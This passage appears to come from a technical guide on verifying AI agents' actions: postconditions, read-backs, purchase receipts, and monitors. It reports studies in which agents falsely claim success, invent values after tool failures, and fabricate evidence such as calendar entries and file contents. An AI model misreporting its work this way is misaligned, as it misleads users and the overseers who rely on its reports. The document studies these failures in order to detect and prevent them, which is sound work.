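A single publisher, pipeworx-io, accounts for 44,227 of the tools, or 45%, and sets all four hints on every one. Leaving it out changes the picture:

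| Share of tools | All publishers | Without pipeworx-io |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| A "destructive" hint that applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Marked as destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

Publishers set the "destructive" hint on 65.8% of all tools. The share in the table is much lower because the hint has no meaning on a tool that only reads data. A hint may also come from a template that nobody adapted to the tool.

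Even complete and accurate hints wouldn't be enough to undo a task. If the airline correctly marked `change_flight` as a tool that alters data and isn't safe to repeat, the harness would still lack the name of the tool that changes the flight back, as well as the fee and deadline for doing so. The hints also provide no idempotency key and no way to look up an unclear outcome. The hint that a call is safe to repeat partly expresses one of the capabilities needed to prevent the eight anomalies, but the hints express none of the others.

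MCP's experimental tasks feature gives the agent a handle for checking on a long-running action. This can help when the outcome is unknown, but the reply containing the handle may get lost. Cancelling a task asks the server to stop but doesn't undo what it has already done. RAC's addition to MCP usefully names a compensating tool but doesn't specify a fee or deadline. A publisher can put these details in the tool's description, but each harness then has to interpret them separately for each tool.

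### Services that can try, confirm and cancel

Mraz and colleagues argue that most services were designed for people, who make few requests and mean most of them. Agents try several options at once and abandon many. One established design that suits them is try-confirm-cancel, in which a change stays provisional until the caller confirms it. For the trip, it would work like this:

```
try:      hold the flight at €900 and the hotel at €700, both until 18:00
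check:    €900 + €700 = €1,600, which is over €1,500
cancel:   release both holds
```

If the hotel had cost €550, the harness would have confirmed both bookings. If the harness had crashed after confirming the flight, it could have restarted and confirmed the hotel before 18:00, as long as the hotel honoured the hold. After 18:00, the user might again have had a flight and no room.

Provisional changes are one of five features that Mraz and colleagues want services to offer:

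| Feature | What the service's owner has to do |
|---|---|
| A task identifier on each request | Pass it on to suppliers, and be able to reverse all of the task's effects |
| Provisional changes | Hold the seat or the money until the agent confirms, or offer a compensation |
| Conditional changes | Reject a change if the data the agent relied on is out of date |
| Declared behaviour | State whether an operation only reads, is safe to repeat or is reversible, and name its inverse |
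| Private versions | Let agents try changes on separate copies, and show any conflicts when merging them |

Temporary holds are a lot to ask of a service. An airline that holds a seat for an hour can't sell it to anyone else during that time, and an agent comparing ten trips might hold ten seats and buy one. The airline would probably want short holds, a fee or a limit on the number per customer. But short holds may expire before an agent finishes a task that takes hours, and Mraz and colleagues leave open how a service should let abandoned holds expire without cutting off work still under way. They haven't built such a service, and their experiments covered only coding agents.

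A service's owner could start with just a read-only quote, which would have been enough to prevent the €900 loss. If the owner also published the cancellation fee and deadline, the harness could use them to decide which booking to make first.

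## Checking that an action took effect

Suppose an assistant asks an airline to move a consultant's flight from Thursday to Friday. The airline returns a success code, and the harness marks the change as done. If the ticket is still for Thursday, the assistant will tell the client to expect the consultant on the wrong day. The harness can catch the error by reading the booking back, and this check is more reliable if the harness sets the expected result beforehand.

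### Writing the postcondition first

A postcondition is a checkable statement of what must be true in the service if the action succeeded. For the flight change, it might be:

```
booking QX7R2M
  passenger:  the consultant
  flight:     EA214 on 2026-12-11, ticketed
  removed:    EA208 on 2026-12-10
  charge:     £35, once
```

The harness should copy these values from the details the consultant approved. If it copied them from the request it sent, and a bug had turned 11 December into 12 December, the postcondition would contain the same wrong date and the check would pass. The full procedure is short:

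```
before:  write the postcondition
         read the current record and save a copy
act:     send the change and keep the identifier in the reply
after:   fetch the record by that identifier, by another route if possible
         compare every field in the postcondition
decide:  confirmed, failed or unknown
```

The saved copy helps show whether the agent's action caused what the harness finds. If the bank lists a £480 payment to Harrow Print, for example, that payment could be last month's. The copy also reveals damage to things the postcondition doesn't cover, such as the consultant's return flight.

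The identifier lets the query find the right record. A search for payments to Harrow could return several, but the bank's number for the new payment matches only one. A booking reference is less useful for confirming a flight change because it stays the same, so the harness should also keep the new ticket number.

Checking a change through a second route can catch faults in the first. Suppose the airline's MCP server updates its own copy of the booking before the airline accepts the change. An agent that checks through that server would see the booking moved to Friday even if the airline then refused the change. The airline's website might show the true booking, unless it reads from the same copy.

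### Confirmed, failed or unknown

The harness has to compare the fields, because a record can exist and still be wrong. In their retry experiments, Mansoor and colleagues used postconditions that required an invoice entry to have the right invoice number and amount. A check only for the entry's existence would have accepted one with no amount.

Their procedure checks the postcondition only after an unclear reply, so it would miss a fault on their own list, in which a service does part of the work and returns a 200 success code. Developers should also run the check after success replies, at least where a mistake would have serious consequences.

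The comparison can end in four ways:

| What the harness finds | Verdict | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| Every field matches | Confirmed | Continues |
| The old record, and the change can no longer arrive | Failed | Tries again or finds an alternative |
| Some fields match, such as a Friday ticket with an £85 charge | Failed, with the differences listed | Corrects the difference or asks; doesn't repeat the action |
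| The old record, but the change may be delayed, or no readable record | Unknown | Checks again later |

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) applies the last row to crashes. If the software crashes before it has confirmed an action's outcome, it records the outcome as unknown after restarting.

Checking postconditions also makes agents' reports of their work more accurate. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) compared matched pairs of runs with and without the check. The check reduced wrong final claims by the equivalent of 40 in 144 pairs. In the 27 pairs where a service had done only part of a job but its reply overstated the result, the reduction was equivalent to 14. Runs with a GPT model showed no improvement, because that model already reported its results cautiously. The check therefore matters most with models that readily claim success, but a developer may not know in advance whether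 their model does.

### What each kind of evidence rules out

A read-back is one of several kinds of evidence. This table runs roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What it rules out | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's statement | Nothing | The agent may not even have sent the request |
| A success code | The request got lost, or the service openly refused it | The service may have ignored part of the request or only queued it |
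| A returned identifier | Usually, that the service created no record | The record may have the wrong details |
| A read-back | The record was missing or wrong when the harness looked | The copy may be out of date, or the service may reverse the change later |
| A later notice from the service | The action failed before the stage that the notice reports | A later stage may fail |
| A signed receipt | Someone altered the confirmation, or the issuer never gave it | The issuer may be mistaken or break its promise |
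| Confirmation from the person or bank affected | The effect never reached them | They may have misread it, or something may change afterwards |

Services usually send later notices through a webhook, a message to a web address that the developer has registered. The harness needs to check that each notice came from the service, since anyone who discovers the address could send a fake one. Notices can also arrive twice or in the wrong order, so the safest response to each one is to fetch the current record. A missing notice is only weak evidence of what happened, because the notice may have been lost.

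Which evidence is strongest can depend on the question. A shop's signed receipt is excellent evidence that it accepted an order, but an unsigned notice from the courier is better evidence that the parcel arrived. A developer should therefore look for evidence of the stage the user cares about.

### An email that bounces

The consultant cares whether her client knows about the new day, which no record at her email provider can establish. Suppose the assistant writes to the client on Monday morning, using an address from an old contact list:

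| Time | What the harness sees | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | A success code and the message number `m-5821` | The provider accepted a message |
| 10:03 | Message `m-5821` in the Sent folder, with the approved address and text | The provider has the message the consultant approved |
| 11:04 | A bounce notice for `m-5821`, reporting that the mailbox doesn't exist | The client didn't receive it |

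The success code and the read-back were both accurate. At 10:03 the harness could have confirmed that the provider had sent this text to this address, but the errand requires a stronger postcondition.

A bounce typically arrives as an ordinary email, possibly hours after the agent has finished. The harness should store the message number with the errand and check the inbox for a notice that contains that number. Otherwise the bounce may sit unread among the consultant's other mail, with nothing to connect it to Friday's meeting.

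A day without a bounce makes delivery more likely but doesn't prove it, because a spam filter can hide or discard a message without notifying the sender. Either a reply from the client or the client's acceptance of the new time in the scheduling service would prove delivery, and the acceptance has the advantage of coming from a different company's records. If neither has arrived by Wednesday, the assistant can suggest that the consultant phone the client, who may still expect her on Thursday.

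### ToolGate

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, describe a harness that accepts a tool's result only when it meets a written postcondition. The harness keeps a list of trusted facts, and each tool has a contract in a form that comes from the logic Tony Hoare published in 1969 for reasoning about programs:

```
{P} t {Q}

P:  what the trusted facts must contain before tool t may run
Q:  what the tool's result must satisfy
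```

If the result satisfies the postcondition Q, ToolGate adds it to the trusted facts. If not, ToolGate discards the result and tries another tool. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about the weather in New York. The first tool returns 72 degrees and sunshine, but its contract also requires the humidity, so ToolGate rejects the result and uses a second tool that also reports humidity. The first result would have answered the question, so a badly chosen postcondition can make ToolGate discard good results.

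The researchers tested ToolGate on three groups of tasks from MCP-Universe, a test suite that uses real MCP servers. They also removed its checks one at a time. The table gives average success rates, with ToolChain*, the strongest of the rival methods, for comparison:

| Version | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ToolGate with both checks | 57.0% | 38.0% |
| Without preconditions | 52.5% | 34.5% |
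| Without postconditions | 46.2% | 30.9% |
| Without either | 37.6% | 27.2% |
| ToolChain* | 51.5% | 34.2% |

With both models, removing ToolGate's postconditions hurt performance more than removing its preconditions. ToolGate's lead over ToolChain* is less certain because each group has only 33 to 45 tasks. With GPT-5.2, its six-point lead in managing code repositories is a difference of two tasks out of 33.

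Postconditions rejected 11.8% of all tool calls, and in over half of those cases the result was empty. Rejecting empty results makes sense for a search that should find something, but it would be a mistake when checking the consultant's calendar, where an empty list may correctly mean that Friday is free.

ToolGate's main limitation for bookings and payments is that its postconditions check the tool's reply. The paper's worked examples are all lookups. If a bank sent a well-formed success reply for a payment it never made, the payment could enter the trusted facts. A developer can keep the design but apply the postcondition, Q, to a read-back instead. As Dip and colleagues point out, someone has to write each postcondition, so it makes sense to start with the tools that change records.

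### Receipts for purchases

Two protocols for purchases by agents specify what evidence of an order the agent should get. Google announced one of them, AP2 (the Agent Payments Protocol), in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires four linked documents:

| Document | Who approves or issues it | What it shows |
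|---|---|---|
| Checkout Mandate | The user, or the agent within limits she approved | Permission to buy this basket |
| Payment Mandate | The user, or the agent within limits she approved | Permission to pay this amount to this merchant |
| Checkout Receipt | The merchant | The merchant accepted or rejected the order |
| Payment Receipt | The merchant's payment processor | The payment succeeded or failed |

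The merchant first signs the basket, including the items and the price. Both mandates contain a digital fingerprint of that signed basket, and each receipt contains a fingerprint of its mandate. If someone later altered the price, the fingerprints would no longer match. In a dispute, the four documents can show what each party saw.

In the protocol's sample, a user lets her agent buy a specific pair of gold trainers from one named shop for up to $200. The shop signs a basket at $199, the agent approves it with its own digital key, and the shop and the payment companies check the purchase against her limits before it goes ahead.

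Neither receipt has a field for delivery. A successful Checkout Receipt gives the status, the issuer, the time, the mandate's fingerprint and an order number (AP2's *Checkout Mandate*). The Payment Receipt adds payment and confirmation numbers (AP2's *Payment Mandate*). By signing the basket, the merchant signals that it will fulfil the order (AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*), so the user has evidence of that promise if the trainers never arrive.

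The documents also cannot prove that the user wanted these trainers. The agent assembles the mandates based on its interpretation of what she wants, and AP2 does not cover how it reaches that interpretation. If she asked for running shoes and approved the gold trainers without reading the screen, every signature would still be valid. When she won't be present for the purchase, the agent must first repeat back what it thinks she wants, which gives her a chance to catch a mistake.

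Her bank may see even less. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely share information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is developing a way for them to do so.

The other protocol, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, relies more on notices sent after the purchase. When the agent completes a purchase, the merchant takes the payment, creates the order and returns a completed status with a link to the order page. Under the protocol's *Agentic Checkout Webhooks API*, the merchant then sends OpenAI a signed notice with the full order each time the order changes. The possible order statuses are created, under manual review, confirmed, cancelled, shipped and fulfilled. The sample notice is for a $112.60 order of one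 pair of running shoes, which have not shipped. An agent that checked only the completed status would have no evidence that the shoes had shipped.

The merchant signs the webhook with a secret it shares with OpenAI, so OpenAI can tell that a notice is genuine, but in a dispute an outsider can't tell which of the two wrote it. AP2's signed receipts are meant to convince outsiders as well. Both protocols rely on the merchant to state that it has fulfilled the order, but the buyer is better placed to confirm that the right shoes arrived.

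For now, most purchases will come with neither kind of evidence. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that no single protocol covers a full purchase across the web. The payments company Eco reports that only about a dozen Shopify merchants supported ChatGPT's Instant Checkout, which used the Agentic Commerce Protocol, before it closed in March 2026. To confirm a purchase, a developer will usually have to combine an order number, a read-back and the shop's confirmation email.

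### The agent that logged itself out

An agent that works through a screen has to judge from the page whether an action worked, and the text that confirms the action can also be a link that undoes it. In one developer's test, an agent running Llama 3.3 70B had to sign in to a practice website. It typed the username and password and clicked the Login button, and the page then showed a Logout link. The agent correctly took this as a sign that it had signed in, but then clicked the link, which signed it out. The Login link came back, and the agent cited it as proof of success.

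This happened in 34 of 89 runs. The developer caught it by checking that the final page showed a Logout link, a condition set before each run and hidden from the agent. With the link further down the page, none of 26 runs failed, but only because the agent's unnecessary click landed on something else.

A better check would have run in the harness after every step. It would have found the Logout link after the third step and ended the task before the agent could click it. The harness could then have opened the account page, which only a signed-in user can see, and looked for the right username. A username on that page is stronger evidence than a link because it also shows which account the agent is using.

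Some agents report success without looking at the page. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent booking flights through a browser. It clicked, skipped the requested snapshot of the page, and said it could see the reservation details. It then created two real Google Calendar events with a reservation number and the status "confirmed", and told the user the booking was complete.

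Anyone who later checked the calendar would have found two entries that seemed to support the agent's claim, but the agent had written both. Evidence should come from a record that the agent can't edit, in this case the airline's booking. The harness could also have blocked the calendar entries until it had a snapshot showing the reservation number.

### How much checking is worthwhile

Each check costs time, money or the user's attention. A rough estimate of what it saves is:

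```
saving = chance that a success reply is wrong
         × share of those faults the check catches
         × loss that catching one avoids
```

Suppose that 1% of success replies hide a missing or wrong change, that a read-back costs 0.1p and catches 90% of these, and that asking the consultant to check takes 25p of her time and catches the rest. A wrong calendar entry costs her £5 in wasted time if nobody notices it. A wrong payment to Harrow costs £480, because the bank can stop it within an hour but can't recover it afterwards. These figures are invented, but they show how the stakes change the answer:

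| | Calendar entry | £480 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without a check | 5p | £4.80 |
| Saving from a read-back | 4.5p | £4.32 |
| Expected loss after the read-back | 0.5p | 48p |
| Is it worth 25p to ask her as well? | No | Yes |

The read-back saves more than it costs in both cases. Asking the consultant is worthwhile only for the payment, and only if the fault rate is high enough. If only 0.1% of success replies were wrong, her check would save less than 5p on the payment, too little to justify interrupting her, while the read-back would still save 43p. A developer can replace the invented rate with a measured one by counting how often read-backs don't match success replies on each service.

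The timing of a check matters as much as its cost. A read-back the next morning would find a wrong payment too late for the bank to stop it. If a payment is final as soon as the bank accepts it, a later check can still keep the agent from paying twice or reporting a payment that never happened, but it can't bring the money back. In that case, the developer should put most of the effort into checking the payee and amount before the agent pays.

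## Making the agent's report match what happened

The harness may have recorded the consultant's flight change as unknown, but she sees only the model's message, which can still read "You're now on Friday's flight." An agent's claim that a task is done is a false success if the service's records show that it isn't.

The model can also state a value that no tool returned. If the airline's reply leaves out the fare difference, the model may make up a figure, such as £35. Muse may have similarly invented the orders it messaged Meta employees about, which they hadn't placed. Reading the booking back can reveal that a reported success was false, but the harness has to compare the model's message with what the tools returned to find an invented value.

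### Counting false successes

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for false successes in 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The runs came from eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Agents failed 1,730 of the runs, and in 616 of those they claimed success in their closing message.

| Tasks | Runs | Failures | False successes, share of failures | False successes, share of all runs |
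|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | about 6% |

False claims of success can be counted as a share of failures, which measures how honest agents are once something has gone wrong, or as a share of all runs, which measures how often they mislead a customer. An agent that fails less often misleads fewer customers even if it is no more honest about its failures. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures, compared with 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, the Qwen model tended to argue that the action must have worked, without checking the records.

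Advani identified these cases with a program that searched the closing messages of failed runs for phrases such as "has been processed" and "all set", and excluded messages that also admitted a problem. Another 361 failures matched both kinds of phrase or neither. If all of those were false successes too, the total would be about 10% of all runs. The method can also overcount, because an agent that fails a task by cancelling a booking it should have left alone may truthfully report that the booking "has been cancelled". A human reviewer agreed with 91.5% of a sample of 200 labels, so the 6% figure is probably about right for these models.

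In a second set of runs, from a test suite called AppWorld, the agents recorded "success" or "fail" in a database, which avoids the problem of wording. They recorded "success" in 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded status. This confirms that agents falsely report success, but it is weak evidence of how often current agents do so, because the models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder) are now old. Newer agents also report false success. When coding agents controlled robots in *RUIBench* (2026), Claude Code claimed completion at the end of 82.1% of its failed runs, and Codex did so in 70.9%.

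### Why telecom looks different

In tau2-bench's telecom tasks, the agent helps a simulated customer fix a phone that the customer can also operate and inspect. If the agent wrongly claims the phone works, the customer can say so. Advani suggests that this check by the customer explains the 3% figure, but calls this a hypothesis because it rests on 15 false successes in a single domain.

Part of the difference may come from the list of phrases, which suits refunds and reservations better than phone repairs. For example, "Your mobile data is working again" contains none of the listed phrases. But even if every unclear telecom failure were a false success, the telecom share would rise only to 21%, less than half the airline figure.

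The simulated customers differ too. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) reports that tau2-bench's developers found customer errors in 16% of telecom conversations, compared with 40–47% for the older simulator they had inherited. If a customer asks for the wrong change, the agent can fail the task but truthfully report what it did, and the phrase search would count that as a false success. Such cases could inflate the airline and retail figures by an unknown amount.

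A fair test would run the same tasks twice and let the customer inspect the result in only one of the runs. Advani's explanation is plausible but unproven until somebody runs that test. A developer doesn't need to wait for it, because the consultant isn't watching the airline's booking system while her assistant works, and the harness can read back the result to check it, as the customer with the phone did.

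### What system cards report

AI developers publish test results for new models in reports called system cards, and Anthropic's now include how often a model's final report contradicts what it did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, gives this rate for training episodes. On tasks that the models had in common, it was 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1.

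Anthropic counted only clear-cut contradictions, and in training tasks rather than customer service, so its rates are not directly comparable with Advani's much higher 6%. Rates were higher on a harder test. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarised Anthropic's June system card, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave dishonest summaries of coding work 65.2% of the time, and Claude Fable 5 4.6% of the time.

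Both comparisons suggest that newer Anthropic models report their work more truthfully than older ones, though the evidence is mostly from code. However, according to the September card, Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that asked it to assert something false, when it judged the harm to be low. A prompt such as "always reassure the customer that the request is complete" could therefore undo some of the improvement.

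### Judges that read the transcript

Developers often use a second language model to judge from an agent's transcript whether the agent completed the task. Advani tested five such judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each was scored by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

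No judge scored above 0.65 under any of the prompts. The best judge, Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.576 with the whole transcript and 0.640 without the agent's closing message. Confident wording made the judges more likely to believe that the agent had finished, whether or not it had. Sonnet still scored only 0.632 when given the full task specification, including the expected actions, so missing information about the task wasn't the main problem.

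Advani also reports a top score of 0.54 for judges on AppWorld, but that score isn't evidence against the judges. All the AppWorld runs in the comparison had failed, so a judge that correctly and confidently rejected every one would have scored 0.5.

### What a word counter can do

A much simpler text classifier did better on tau2-bench, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. It counts words and pairs of words in a run and learns from labelled examples which ones tend to accompany false success, such as "successfully" and "refund of".

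Unlike the judges, the classifier had trained on hundreds of labelled runs from the same kind of service. The labels may also have helped it, because every false success had to contain a phrase from Advani's list, while real successes didn't have to. Hiding the 30 most useful words barely changed its score, which makes this less of a worry. In that test, though, the classifier had already seen other runs of the same tasks.

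Suppose agents report success to 1,000 customers and, as in Advani's data, about 70 of the reports are false. The classifier flags the 100 most suspicious:

| | False reports | True reports |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 880 |

Checking the tenth of reports that the classifier flags finds 72% of the false ones. According to Advani, the best judge found only 13% at the same flagging rate, but the two figures aren't comparable. Nearly half of the reports in the judge's sample were false, so flagging a tenth of them could have found at most about 21%. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of false reports, and the classifier still scores higher on it.

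The classifier can't establish what happened in any single case. It doesn't check the booking, so it gives "Your flight has been changed" the same score whether or not the flight was changed. When Advani had a model rewrite 50 honest admissions of failure in a confident style, the classifier's verdict changed on only 10. The classifier also transfers poorly between services. The simplest version scored 0.69 when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, and it needed 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new service to reach 0.83.

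Where the harness can easily read back results from the service, it can check every change. The classifier is more useful where only a person can check, such as in a service with no way to look up an outcome, because that person can use it to decide where to look first.

### Values that no tool returned

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) call the second kind of misreport *fabrication after tool failure*, which is also the title of their paper. They asked a model for exact values that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance or a flight's status. The harness made the model call the tool, and the tool always returned something unusable. The main results cover 688 questions and one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was prompted to base its answer on what the tool returned.

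| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| A server error or a timeout | Error | 0.0% |
| A reply cut off before the value | Success | 3.5% |
| No data | Success | 8.1% |
| A reply without the needed field | Success | 14.0% |
| Outdated or unavailable data | Success | 18.6% |
| Garbled text in place of the value | Success | 23.3% |
| `[REDACTED]` in place of the value | Success | 45.3% |

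Overall, 14.10% of the replies were dishonest. The model reported every open failure truthfully, so the problem was mainly that it didn't recognise failures the tool had marked as successes.

Replies classed as "dishonest" include those where the model invents a balance of $4,182.30, blames a policy that doesn't exist, or repeats the tool's useless content as if it were the answer. The 45.3% figure overstates the danger from redacted replies, because "Your balance is [REDACTED]" counts as a fabrication even though few people would act on it.

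Some agents also fabricate evidence of success. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that couldn't download a file because their tools were broken, so they made up its contents, saved them under the user's files and reported success. A check that the file exists would pass, so the harness needs to verify where the file came from, which it can do by recording the download itself.

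### One added instruction

Sethi and colleagues then told the model to begin every answer with one of two lines:

```
retrieval_status: OK
retrieval_status: FAILED
```

The instruction listed what counts as a failure, including errors, empty results, redacted values and unreadable text. With it, dishonest replies fell from 97 of 688 (14.10%) to 6 (0.87%). Telling the model to check the tool's result, without giving it a way to declare failure, reduced dishonest replies only to 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs a permitted alternative to answering. None of the nine agent frameworks they examined includes instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

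The harness can also reject any reply that lacks the line and ask again. When the model declared a failure, the rest of its reply was honest more than 99% of the time, but when it left the line out, 46–49% of its replies were fabrications.

A developer should test this result on other models before relying on it. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an older model, and the researchers tried a different instruction on three other models that also fabricated values (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b). With the prompts from three popular frameworks, between 3.6% and 6.1% of replies were still dishonest despite the status line. Every tool call in the test failed, so a model that always wrote `FAILED` would have scored perfectly. A developer should therefore also measure how often the instruction makes the model reject a good result.

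If a reply has a success code but contains `[REDACTED]` or no value, the harness can turn it into an explicit error before the model reads it. Sethi and colleagues expect this to reduce dishonest replies, since the model handled explicit errors well, but they haven't tested it.

### When the wrong value looks normal

A model can follow an instruction about handling failures only if something shows it that a failure occurred. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford tested this in November for *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), injecting faults while agents worked with real files, databases and a local web server. The agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In one version of the test, the prompt told the agents to report unavailable data and never to state a value that no tool had returned.

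| Fault | Fabricated answers, ordinary prompt | With the honesty instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Permission denied | 15% | 6% |
| Sign-in required | 13% | 7% |
| Network error | 14% | 10% |
| Partial data | 38% | 40% |

In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table and gave no error. The agent added them up and reported revenue of $32,000, when the true total was $48,750. In a sense, it would have obeyed the honesty instruction, because every number it used came from a tool.

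The two studies tested different kinds of incomplete data, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. Sethi and colleagues cut the data off before the requested value, which left an obvious gap and caused the fewest dishonest replies of any false success status. Kaynar and colleagues left plausible rows that were enough to calculate an answer, and this caused the most fabrications.

Agents that accepted bad data rarely checked it again. In 91% of runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, they repeated the call at most once. Writing out their reasoning before acting gave them some chance to spot the problem. Without that step, fabricated answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of all runs with a fault, and from 38% to 52% of runs with partial data. But written reasoning can also be used to justify a false claim, as with the Qwen model in Advani's data, so developers shouldn't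 rely on it.

### A monitor that checks the tools' output

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor. While the agent works, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviews each step after the first visible error and can send the agent advice. When the agent submits an answer, the monitor checks it in this order:

```
answer gives a sum, average or count:
    recalculate it from the rows the tools returned
answer gives other values:
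    look for them in the tools' output
answer gives no value that code can check:
    ask the agent to restate its result
everything passes:
    ask a model whether the agent answered the right question
```

Ordinary code does everything except the last check. If a check fails, the agent can revise its answer once, so a correct result that was wrongly rejected isn't necessarily lost.

| Outcome | No monitor | Monitor without the last check | Full monitor |
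|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Admitted failure or gave no result | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |

The figures come from 2,100 runs per version. Fabrication fell for all four models, although Claude Haiku also gave fewer correct answers. Some of the gain probably came from Sonnet 4.6's advice, since it is a stronger model than any of the agents it supervised. With partial data, the full monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Its step-by-step review starts only after a visible error, and the partial data caused none. The agent's sum also looks correct because it matches the rows the agent received. To catch this fault, the harness has to test the data itself, as the count checks do when they withhold a value they can't confirm.

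The monitor succeeded where Advani's judges failed because most of its final checks don't rely on a model's opinion. An early version asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. It did little better than the judges, so Kaynar and colleagues replaced that check with code.

Language models can still judge well if they have the right evidence. In *MultiVerse*, judges compared the changes in a simulated service's database with those in a reference solution, and a separate check compared the agent's final message with a reference message. The judges agreed with human reviewers in 92–100% of audited cases. In *RUIBench*, a fresh judge that saw only the final camera images recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, although the agents had received the same images. In *An Evaluation of Data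 Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a judge compared an agent's claim with its tool calls and found that the agent hadn't properly completed its task of emailing the staff handbook to a new employee.

Advani's judges did poorly even with a list of the expected actions, which doesn't fit this explanation neatly. However, they still had to work out from a long conversation which actions the agent had taken, and they were older models. Stronger judges might do better now. Live use has no reference solution to compare with, so the nearest equivalent is the postcondition and the read-back.

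A sentence can be false even if the number in it appears in the tools' output. If the airline quotes £35 for the flight change and the payment then fails, the assistant could still write "I've paid the £35 fare difference", and the monitor would find the number in the quote. The monitor also rejects an answer only if none of its main values appears in the output, so an answer with one real number can pass even if another is invented. Claims about actions need to be checked against the service's record of the action.

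### A report built by the harness

The safest way to prevent a false report is to take that part of the message away from the model. The harness already has a list of the actions the consultant approved and a verdict for each. It can write the report from those:

```
for each approved action:
    confirmed:      DONE, with what was checked and when
    failed:         NOT DONE, with the reason
    not attempted:  NOT DONE, with what it is waiting for
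    unknown:        UNKNOWN, with the next step
```

Suppose the airline doesn't reply to the request to change the flight. The consultant would receive this:

| Action | Status | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Move the client meeting to Friday 11 December, 14:00 | Done | The scheduling service showed the new time at 10:05 |
| Change booking QX7R2M to flight EA214 for £35 | Unknown | The airline didn't reply at 10:06, and the booking still showed Thursday at 10:16. The change may still go through, so please don't make it yourself. Next check at 10:30 |
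| Update your calendar | Not done | Waiting for the flight |
| Email the client | Not done | Waiting for the flight |

The harness should copy the date, price and flight number from the confirmed record, or from the approved request if the outcome is unknown, and do any arithmetic itself. If no tool returned a value, the report should mark it as missing. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) uses a similarly strict rule in its test environment, where a second step counts only if it contains the exact identifier the first step produced.

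Each line of the agent's report should state only what the harness checked. After an email is sent, the report can include "Your email provider accepted the message at 10:34" but not "The client knows about Friday." For payments, it should also include the number of payments the harness found, because agents rarely report duplicates themselves.

The model can still explain the options and answer questions, but it shouldn't separately say whether the errand succeeded. "You're all set for Friday!" above the table would mislead anyone who stops reading there. The harness can put the table first and limit the model to suggestions, such as looking for another flight if the change fails. The harness should describe the whole errand as done only when every line in the table is done.

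At 10:30 the harness checks the booking again. If it shows Friday's flight and one £35 charge, the harness changes that line to "Done", updates the calendar and sends the email. If the outcome is still unknown by the afternoon, the report should give the consultant the airline's phone number and the time of the original request, so she can ask someone who can see the booking.

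## Testing the agent before release and auditing it in use

The consultant can use a report built from checked records to see how one errand ended. The developer also needs to know, before release and during use, how often errands end badly.

### Repeating the same errand

A single successful run shows that the assistant can move the meeting and the flight, but not that it will manage it again tomorrow. The usual measure of this is pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed. If each attempt succeeds 95% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chances multiply:

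```
 1 attempt:    0.95
 5 attempts:   0.95^5  = 0.77
20 attempts:   0.95^20 = 0.36
```

An agent that fails one errand in twenty will get through twenty in a row only about a third of the time. Some published results instead report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That measure suits drafting a letter, where someone can discard the bad drafts, but not making a payment, because a wrong payment can't be discarded.

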